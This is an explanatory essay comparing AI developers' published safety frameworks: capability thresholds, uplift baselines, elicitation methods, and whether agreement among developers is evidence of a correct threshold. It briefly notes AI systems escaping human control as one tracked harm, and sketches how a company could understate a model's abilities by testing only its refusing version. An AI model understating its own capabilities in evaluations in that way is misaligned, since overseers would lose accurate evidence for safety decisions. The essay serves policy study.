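# When AI developers should adopt one another's safety thresholds, and how they can check the reasons behind them

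## What are safety thresholds, and what can one developer borrow from another?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer describes the model capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. These policies cover a few extreme harms, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, lists twelve companies that had published one, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

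Most of the twelve policies rely on thresholds. A threshold is a level, set in advance, at which the developer must examine a model more closely, add protection, or stop. One reason to set the level early is that protection against a biological or cyber threat can take a long time to build. Another, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that safety decisions tend to become ad hoc without a preset threshold. The Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were the six companies just named.

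Setting a safety threshold is hard, so a developer may reasonably want to adopt one that a competitor has already worked out. What the developer would be adopting depends on the kind of threshold and its parts.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Forum distinguishes thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. It is easy to measure and has some value as a warning, because models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a very large model may have only harmless abilities. The Forum therefore recommends using compute thresholds at most as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

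A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators use one when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This kind of threshold is the closest to what people care about, but also the hardest to apply. In the simplest case, a developer would have to multiply three quantities: the number of people who attempt an attack, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. Aviation regulators can estimate such numbers from accident records and well-understood failures, but AI developers have almost no comparable history. Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Forum wants others besides the developers to take part in that decision.

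A capability threshold is a described level of ability, such as being able to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for an ability far more easily than they can estimate a risk. But in the product above, ability mainly affects the chance of success. A capability threshold doesn't account for how many people will try, and it can miss much about how people will use the model after release.

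To set an outcome-based threshold, a developer starts with a catastrophe it wants to prevent, writes down scenarios that could lead to it, and asks whether the model would make any of them possible. Meta's framework works this way. This approach ties the threshold closely to real harm, but a complete and realistic set of scenarios is difficult to write and test.

Capability thresholds have become the usual choice, appearing in nine of the twelve policies METR reviewed. The Frontier Model Forum explains their popularity as a compromise, because capabilities track danger better than compute does and are easier for developers to measure than risk. That is a good reason to use capability thresholds, but it doesn't support setting them at any particular level.

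### Threat models, uplift and baselines

A capability threshold should rest on a threat model, an account of who could cause harm with a model, by what steps, and what the model adds at each step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start from a disaster and work back to the help an attacker would need, or start from what a model can do and work forward to possible misuse. They draw on expert consultation, forecasting, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. Developers can then use the threat model to identify which abilities matter. A model may add much more danger by helping with a step that defeats most attackers than by helping with one that any attacker could already manage.

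Developers call this added help uplift. It is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with a stated alternative, called the baseline. If *p*(model) is the share of people who complete the task with the model and *p*(baseline) is the share who complete it without the model, uplift is *p*(model) − *p*(baseline).

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model exceeds a developer's limit. In a hypothetical test, 2% of untrained groups complete a task with the tools of 2021, 10% with everything freely available today (including other companies' models), and 12% with a new model. The new model's uplift is ten percentage points over the 2021 baseline but two over today's. A developer with a limit of five points would have to act if it used the 2021 baseline, but could carry on if it used today's.

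A baseline fixed in a past year keeps the measure steady, but it becomes outdated as the world changes, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline stays current, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep," in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows even though no single model crosses a threshold.

### From trigger to release

A developer rarely has to abandon a model that crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that apply in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks the abilities that could lead to extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. Once a model has crossed it, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the developer may train the model further or release it, given its safeguards. The developer has to judge how capable the model is, how well the safeguards work,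 and how well society could withstand misuse.

The answer also depends on the release condition, meaning how the developer makes the model available: to its own staff, to vetted customers, through a public interface, or as open weights that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it reaches outside users. At each stage, the company assesses the model and its safeguards together.

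OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through this sequence in 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the two cyber levels in its framework. That doubt alone led to restrictions. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI released Astra that month and, in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (OpenAI,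 2026). Meeting the threshold meant that OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards before the launch, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were sufficient.

### The layers of one biology threshold

A threshold has several layers, including its wording, which is the part outsiders usually quote. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out these layers unusually clearly for biological and chemical weapons, where it has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but Axios reported that August that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

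| Layer | OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry |
|---|---|
| Harm to avoid | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Threat model | Non-state actors attack more often, and with a greater chance of doing so, using known kinds of agent |
| Wording | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
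| Tests and cut-offs | Automated tests with scores fixed in advance as warning signs; deeper studies where the evidence is unclear |
| Required safeguards | Security controls at the High standard; protection against misuse at the High standard before external release |
| Who decides | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees |

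Almost every term in the wording narrows the threshold. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a model that helps only trained specialists does not meet this level. "Known" excludes the invention of new agents, which OpenAI covers under Critical. "Counterfactual" means that the help is measured against a baseline, here unlimited access to the tools of 2021. "Meaningful" is less precise, because OpenAI attaches no number to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that all the Forum's members use similarly imprecise terms ("significant", "meaningful" or "material") and leave each developer to judge how much help that is. Two developers could therefore publish the same threshold but apply it at different levels of help.

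A developer's tests give such a sentence practical meaning. OpenAI runs automated evaluations that cover the stages of an attack from first idea to release, including whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work. Because an attacker would try to get round a model's refusals, the company tests a version that almost never refuses, at the most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. Drawing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better method.

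Each automated test has a cut-off, which OpenAI calls an "indicative threshold". If the scores stay below the cut-offs, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached High. It may also find that the model has reached High, or ask for a deeper study, for instance by expert testers or in a laboratory. The group weighs all the evidence, including how robust the tests were, so no score is decisive on its own. Someone who has only the framework cannot work out which result would lead OpenAI to declare a model High, because the chapter on measurement gives no figures for the cut-offs and much of the decision depends on the group's judgement.

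The safeguards layer is similarly detailed. OpenAI must identify how the planned release could lead to the harm, match safeguards to each pathway, and choose how to measure whether they work. It may argue that the model refuses harmful requests even under pressure, that monitoring will catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

### Borrowing one layer without the others

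OpenAI has borrowed individual layers from other developers. In footnotes to its framework, it notes that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel a procedure of Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. It did not also adopt its competitors' biology thresholds. Anthropic, for instance, compared its models with the resources available online in 2023, while OpenAI kept 2021 as its baseline.

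Some policies include one layer without another, according to METR's tallies of the policies as they stood in December 2025. Magic and xAI had capability thresholds but no commitment on elicitation. Amazon had conditions for halting a deployment but none for halting development. Naver would halt a deployment in some circumstances, although METR found no capability thresholds in its policy. The tallies cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may test more or less carefully than its policy requires.

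A developer can copy another's threshold without changing what it does. Suppose a company adopts OpenAI's biology threshold word for word. It then tests the public version of its model, which refuses most questions about pathogens, counts each refusal as a failed answer, and reports that the model is below the threshold. Under OpenAI's procedure, the same model might have exceeded it. Or suppose the company tests well and finds that its model exceeds the threshold, but has adopted no rule about what must happen next. In both cases, the company can truthfully say it has the same threshold as OpenAI, but its users and the public are no safer.

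Conversely, a company that keeps the wording of its own threshold but adopts a competitor's elicitation methods may find abilities it had been missing, and so apply the threshold to models it would previously have judged to fall below it.

### What "adopting" can mean

Adopting another developer's threshold can mean any of four things, which require different amounts of trust.

A developer may replace its own threshold with another company's. If that threshold is too high or too low, the developer adopts the mistake too.

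A developer may accept another's rule as a minimum and remain free to be stricter. The Frontier Model Forum mentions such an arrangement, in which developers would commit to standards at least as stringent as the prevailing ones and share enough information about their safeguards for others to know what the prevailing standards are. If the rule is too lax, accepting it as a minimum does less damage than copying it, because the developer can keep its own stricter one, but a rule that is too strict still binds the developer.

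A developer can instead run a competitor's tests on its own model. This gives it evidence about that model, which it can judge against its own cut-off. It needs to know how the competitor ran the tests, because the settings, tools and elicitation can change the score.

Finally, a developer may rely on a competitor's finding about a similar model and do less testing or add fewer protections itself. The version of Google's framework that the Forum describes had a similar provision, which let Google adjust its security level for a model whose capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. OpenAI makes a comparable inference about its own models. When it derives a smaller model from one it has already found to be below High, it ordinarily adds no further safety measures unless it has reason to suspect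 a significant gain in capability. But OpenAI knows how it made both models. A developer usually knows much less about a competitor's model, so the inference is weaker, and this act requires the most trust of the four.

Before borrowing from a competitor's threshold, a developer should ask whether the competitor's threat model, tests and safeguards support setting the threshold where it is, and whether the same reasoning applies to its own model and users. A yes to one question doesn't settle the other. For example, OpenAI may be right that monitoring and access controls make a model it rates High safe enough to offer through its own service. A company that publishes its model's weights still couldn't rely on that conclusion, because it can't monitor how people use the downloaded copies or take them back.

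## How far do published thresholds agree, and how did they come to agree?

Of the twelve published frameworks that METR compared, eleven cover biological weapons, at least ten cover cyber attack and six cover the automation of AI research. Two developers that cover the same danger may still set their thresholds at different points.

The table below summarises the thresholds of seven developers. Anthropic's row follows version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's row follows version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, which may be out of date given the planned rewrite. The other five rows follow the wording METR collected in December 2025, which the companies may have changed since. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

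| Developer and version | Biology | Cyber attack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons. A second threshold covers models that replace the scarce experts needed to invent new ones | None | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation |
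| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High: gives novices meaningful help, over 2021 tools, to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat with no human help | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a broad goal | High: equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research |
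| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Has sped up AI progress substantially over historical rates, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | Small groups of low or moderate skill succeed at complex laboratory work. Further scenarios cover skilled groups | Takes over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, finds and exploits critical zero-days before defenders do, or runs large-scale scams | None |
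| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | High: helps a medium-skilled actor with a known CBRN weapon, or an expert with a new one. Critical: greatly eases a known weapon for a low-skilled actor, or helps an expert with a highly dangerous new one | High: helps low- to medium-skilled actors mount highly disruptive attacks. Critical: helps low-skilled actors exploit major flaws, or experts carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | High: does several days of general work alone, or most coding at expert level. Critical: automates AI research at a fraction of the human cost |
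| Amazon, as of December 2025 | Gives a non-expert enough help, beyond public tools, to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably | Lets a moderately skilled actor discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Replaces human researchers and fully automates the development of frontier models that pose severe risk |
| xAI, as of December 2025 | The released system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | None | None that METR records |

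### Biology: a shared idea

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an "emerging industry consensus" on a core biology threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift". It drew the threshold from discussions with experts in universities, companies and government, and from its six members' frameworks, which it described as slight variations on one another.

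The Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring how much models help low-skilled attackers. Several members, but not all, also track help to trained biologists or state programmes. The Forum warned that advice may not be enough to get an attacker into a laboratory or past controls on dangerous materials. It therefore recommended using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or safeguards.

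The Forum's appendix makes the thresholds look more alike than the full frameworks do, because the Forum listed only those on which it saw consensus and left out several of Meta's scenarios.

The members have not settled how much help is "significant", though the Forum suggested that they might agree on a definition. Google DeepMind has since dropped the word. In the version that the Forum quoted, the test was whether a model could "significantly assist" a poorly resourced actor. In version 3.0, published four months after the Forum's brief, the test is whether the help adds expected harm at severe scale. A company applying the new wording has to estimate harm as well as the model's ability, and decide what counts as severe.

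Baselines differ too. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set its baseline at 2023, two years later than OpenAI's, and assumed that the attackers had money and up to a year but no expertise to begin with. Amazon uses whatever research and tools are public at the time of the test. Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI but names no year. If all four companies tested the same model in 2026, Amazon would probably find the least uplift, because its baseline includes everything that other developers have since made public. The Forum called the choice of baseline an open question.

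The term "non-expert" also covers different kinds of people. OpenAI's novice has a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft would call a similar person medium-skilled, and sets a separate, higher threshold for helping low-skilled people. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" could be an experienced engineer who has never studied biology. Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources, so a skilled biologist with little money might qualify.

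Whether a threshold uses "and" or "or" can matter as much as how it describes the attacker. A model that enabled a group of undergraduates to grow a known pathogen but gave them no help in spreading it could reach OpenAI's High level, which requires only that novices can create the threat. It could also fit one of Meta's scenarios, in which small groups consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. It would fall short of Amazon's threshold, which requires producing *and* deploying a weapon. The Forum's consensus statement uses "or", as does the version of Anthropic's threshold in its appendix. But the Anthropic policy that took effect two days after the Forum's brief uses "and", as does the July 2026 version. A company that adopted the Forum's sentence would therefore have a stricter rule on this point than Anthropic or Amazon.

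xAI, which was not a Forum member in mid-2025, limits something else. It built a set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and will release a system only if it answers fewer than one in twenty of the restricted ones. A model with expert knowledge could pass if it refused reliably enough. The limit tells xAI something about its safeguards, but it can't show whether the underlying model has the ability that the other six companies are trying to detect.

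### Cyber attack: less to agree on

As part of a proposal for common minimums, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026 and found that Anthropic had none. Anthropic's 2025 policy had listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as something to investigate, but deferred setting a threshold. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic continued to test for the ability, but its policy no longer said that any result would require stronger safeguards. None of the changes Anthropic has logged since, up to version 3.4, adds a cyber threshold.

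OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's only level are close. Anterola and colleagues read both as describing help that makes large attacks on defended targets possible, and thought a common threshold was feasible for these levels. However, a model reaches OpenAI's level if it can give such help, while it reaches Google DeepMind's only if the company also expects that ability to cause severe additional harm. A model that few attackers could obtain might therefore reach OpenAI's level but not Google DeepMind's.

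OpenAI's Critical level had no counterpart in the other two companies' frameworks when Anterola and colleagues compared them. A month later, in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level.

Comparing more companies changes the result somewhat. Microsoft's Critical level includes enabling a well-resourced expert to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, which is close to the second half of OpenAI's definition. But Microsoft measures the help an attacker receives, while OpenAI considers what a model can do by itself once given a goal. Meta describes a scenario in which a model automatically finds flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and exploits them before defenders can fix them. This overlaps with the first half of OpenAI's definition.

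The most exact cyber threshold in METR's collection comes from Magic, a small developer of coding models. Among other conditions, Magic asks whether a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. It also asks whether a malicious actor as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure using the model, given three months and $1 million of computing. Of the seven companies in the table, only Meta gives a comparable figure for cyber attack, which is one month.

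xAI has moved in the opposite direction. In its 2025 framework it relied on its models' refusals, citing outside tests that put their hacking ability below that of a human professional. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an earlier draft had contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version of August 2025. They add that the results of xAI's Grok 4 on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

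### Automated AI research: similar measures, different speeds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat a sharp rise in the pace of AI progress as a danger sign, but they disagree about how sharp the rise must be. Anterola and colleagues concluded that a single threshold based on that pace could cover all three companies' wording.

Anthropic requires the pace of AI progress to double, so that AI improves in one year as much as it otherwise would in two. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level requires a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace must continue for several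 months. If automation tripled the pace of research at both companies, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI test. Google DeepMind requires progress to accelerate "substantially" and gives no figure.

The three companies also have tests based on replacing staff, which are harder for another company to adopt. Anthropic asks whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI. OpenAI's High level compares the model with an assistant given to every OpenAI researcher. A company that copied any of these tests would have to apply it to its own staff, and a team of thirty may be much easier to replace than a team of a thousand.

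Thresholds also differ in whether a forecast can meet them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a November 2026 stock-market filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. The company based this on its expectations of progress and of future models, rather than on what current models had done. In the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic concluded that the model itself had not met the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. Anthropic's policy allows both findings because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. A forecast could not meet OpenAI's test of several months of faster progress, although OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research agent, might give earlier warning.

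METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data shortly before and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This supports the claim that the work has sped up, but Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with the pace expected without much help from AI, not with the previous year's pace.

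The remaining companies agree even less. Amazon and Microsoft describe fully automated research but name no rate of progress. Meta has no separate threshold for automated research, but treats it as something that could strengthen a model's other dangerous abilities and considers it when testing for those.

### Two comparisons of whole frameworks

Thresholds are only one element of a framework. METR also counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of eight others:

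| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Elicitation of a model's full abilities | 7 |

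The companies agree most on having some form of safeguards, oversight and revisions. Fewer commit to stopping development or to testing thoroughly for what a model can do, the promises most likely to slow a company down. Policies counted together also differ in content. METR includes xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, for instance, even though xAI's biology limit applies to a system's answers rather than its capabilities.

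Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, tried to measure how much each policy contained. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), giving less for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

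Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%, three times the median. The companies had evidently not all adopted the same good practices, and even Anthropic could have improved its score a good deal by copying from the others.

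| Group of criteria | Median | Composite of the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |

The composite did worst on analysis and evaluation, the group that includes setting and justifying thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. A developer could find strong examples among its competitors of how to organise oversight, but much less to copy when deciding where to set a threshold.

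These scores cover only documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises in them. The researchers did not judge whether the commitments were good, so a threshold set far too high could still score well. They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the rewrite. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%. The ranking depends heavily on what an assessor looks at. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also covers companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The gap between the median and the composite matters more here than the ranking, and changing a few disputed scores would not remove it.

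### From one proposal to twenty signatories

METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this first policy defined capability levels, matched each with the protections it would require, and committed Anthropic to pause if the protections were not ready in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. METR first compared such policies in August 2024, when it had three to study.

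By then a political agreement had given many more companies a reason to write one. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. This shared promise probably explains much of the resemblance in structure, since companies as different as Magic, the Korean internet company Naver, G42 and xAI all had to fulfil it and could look at published examples. But under the commitments each company could choose its own levels.

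Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and note that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published one. No Chinese company appears among METR's twelve, although the Shanghai AI Laboratory has adopted a framework with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The agreement described above is therefore only among companies that chose to publish.

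Laws may now be pushing frameworks closer together. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use, and the European Union's code of practice calls for measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws, so later developers must now follow some of the first few developers' practices. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

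Frameworks have also diverged after publication. Anthropic (2026) lists nine versions of its framework up to July 2026, five of them from that year. In 2025, its first threshold for AI research was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The 2026 policy replaced this with the much more demanding tests described above. A competitor that had copied the 2025 threshold would now have one that Anthropic no longer uses.

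### Which resemblances come from copying?

OpenAI's footnotes are the clearest evidence of borrowing. In them, OpenAI credits Anthropic and Meta for procedures and criteria, but not for the level of any threshold.

Outside advisers are another documented route. SaferAI, which has firm views about what frameworks should contain, worked on G42's framework, and SecureBio helped xAI with a test. Neither case shows that the same adviser brought the same threshold to two companies. The Forum's discussions come closer to showing this, since its members met with biosecurity experts before it announced a consensus. But the members had already published the frameworks on which the Forum based its statement. The discussions may have influenced some of those frameworks, or they may only have helped the Forum describe what the companies had written separately.

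From the start, Anthropic has wanted other companies to copy it. It calls its approach "exportable", and in 2024 it described its policy as an example from which other companies might draw. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This is a believable way for practices to spread, but Amodei has an interest in making this claim, and he gives no example of a threshold that spread this way.

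Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's results if it has strong evidence that the competitor reduces an important risk significantly better, and if it could do the same at similar cost. This promise covers safeguards but does not cover adopting a competitor's threshold.

The wording collected by METR suggests more copying than the companies acknowledge. Some shared phrases mean little. Anthropic and OpenAI both call their policies living documents, but so do many organisations. Others are harder to put down to chance:

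- Anthropic's 2025 policy and Microsoft's framework both give "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" as an example of a dangerous cyber ability, and both go straight on to developing complex malware.
- OpenAI and Microsoft both describe an expert who can "develop a highly dangerous novel threat", and both write of novel strategies against hardened targets.
- Anthropic refers to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and Magic uses the same words with "compute" added before "scaling".

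In each case, one company probably copied the other or both used a common source. The texts alone don't show who wrote the words first. Anthropic published the first framework, but it had no threshold for AI research until October 2024, so it may not be the source of the phrase it shares with Magic.

An outsider can also infer little about a company's commitments from shared wording, such as the phrase about zero-day exploit chains. Microsoft used it to illustrate its High level, which affects how the company may deploy a model. Anthropic used it to describe an ability that needed more study, and said that neither the threshold nor the necessary safeguards were clear yet.

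## When is agreement among developers evidence that a threshold is right?

If five competitors have all set their biology thresholds at the same level, a developer that has none has a fair case for following them. The competitors may have tested more models, employed more biologists, or run volunteer trials that a small company couldn't afford. They may also have seen classified or confidential evidence about what attackers are trying to do.

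Philosophers disagree about how far this kind of reliance is reasonable. John Hardwig argued that a layperson relies on an expert blindly, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts* that someone who lacks those reasons may still have good grounds for thinking that the expert has them. For instance, a developer that hasn't seen a competitor's confidential results might still know that the competitor employs experienced virologists and has predicted its own models' abilities well.

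Many developers also know enough to check some of a competitor's judgments. A developer with good data of its own on cyber attacks can check how well a competitor judges those before trusting it on biology. Such checks can justify trusting one competitor, but how much more weight five competitors deserve depends on how they came to agree.

### What each additional developer adds

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than the individuals in it. *Jury Theorems*, an encyclopedia entry on his result and later versions of it, gives the conditions. People vote on a question that has one right and one wrong answer. Each has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%, and whether one person is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers,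 to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

If five developers independently decide whether models with a certain ability need stronger safeguards, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three (31%), four (36%) or five (17%) of them are right. If four of the developers copy the fifth, the majority is right only when the fifth is, which is 70% of the time.

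A developer that knows all five agree can use Bayes' rule to work out how far their agreement should change its mind. It multiplies its odds that the shared answer is right by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the answer is right divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer is wrong. For one verdict, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. For five independent verdicts, it is that number to the fifth power, or about 69, which would take a developer from even odds to about 99% confidence. Five copies of one verdict still have a ratio of only 2.3, which would leave the same developer 70% confident.

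Goldman uses the same rule for the cases in between. If experts X and Y both believe a claim, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by:

P(Y agrees with X, if X is right) / P(Y agrees with X, if X is wrong)

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. An expert who follows the first 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, is therefore no more useful as a second opinion than one who always follows. But a developer that reads a competitor's reasons and looks for mistakes can add evidence even if it runs no tests. If it would endorse a sound threshold 90% of the time and a mistaken one 50% of the time, its agreement is 1.8 times as likely when the threshold is sound, and would raise an observer's confidence in the threshold from 70% to about 81%.

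*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes the claim that a mere follower's agreement never adds evidence, arguing that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. This objection has some merit when nobody knows how reliable the original source is. If a company chose carefully whom to copy, its good opinion of that source is some evidence that the threshold is right, though usually much weaker evidence than a fresh set of tests.

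Philosophers also disagree about what to assume when nobody knows how the experts formed their views. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts as independent until there is reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their views from the same source. His caution is appropriate for AI developers, some of whom have openly borrowed from one another's frameworks.

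### How developers can err together without copying

Developers that have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake. *Jury Theorems* describes several common causes that make people right or wrong together, including shared evidence, concepts and methods. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, met with biosecurity experts before announcing their consensus on biology. If developers all test models with written questions, and those questions don't cover the practical skills at which most attackers fail, the developers will all misjudge the danger in the same direction.

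A standard statistical formula gives a sense of how much this matters for numerical estimates, such as how much uplift would be dangerous. If *n* developers make equally accurate estimates, and *r* is the correlation between any two developers' errors, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Six developers with a correlation of 0.6 count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6), or 1.5 independent developers. Twelve would count as just under 1.6, and no number of them could count as more than about 1.7. Three developers with a correlation of only 0.2 would count as 2.1, more than the six. These correlations are hypothetical, but they show why the number of signatures on a consensus statement can mislead. Goldman likewise concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

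Shared evidence can also make a group less reliable than one person. As *Jury Theorems* points out, people who are right about most questions may usually be wrong about one misleading kind, such as trials in which honest-seeming witnesses lie. If the evidence about a threshold were misleading, each of five developers might have only a 30% chance of being right. Even if they judged that evidence separately, their majority would be right about 16% of the time, and adding developers would lower that figure.

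### Information cascades

Developers publish their frameworks one after another, so later developers can see what earlier ones decided, but they can't always see the test results behind those decisions. Economists showed in 1992 that in this situation a whole group can reach the wrong answer even when everyone in it reasons well.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each also has a private tip, equally reliable for everyone. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The next person infers that tip from the choice. It cancels her own tip for B, so she follows the initial odds, which slightly favour A, and goes there too. She would have gone to A whatever her tip, so her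 choice gives the person behind her no new information. Everyone ends up at A, even though the tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. It begins when a person does best to follow earlier choices regardless of his or her own information. A simplified version of their model, from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, fits developers well. Imagine that Alder, Birch and Cedar are companies choosing in turn between a strict and a lax threshold, with no initial reason to prefer either:

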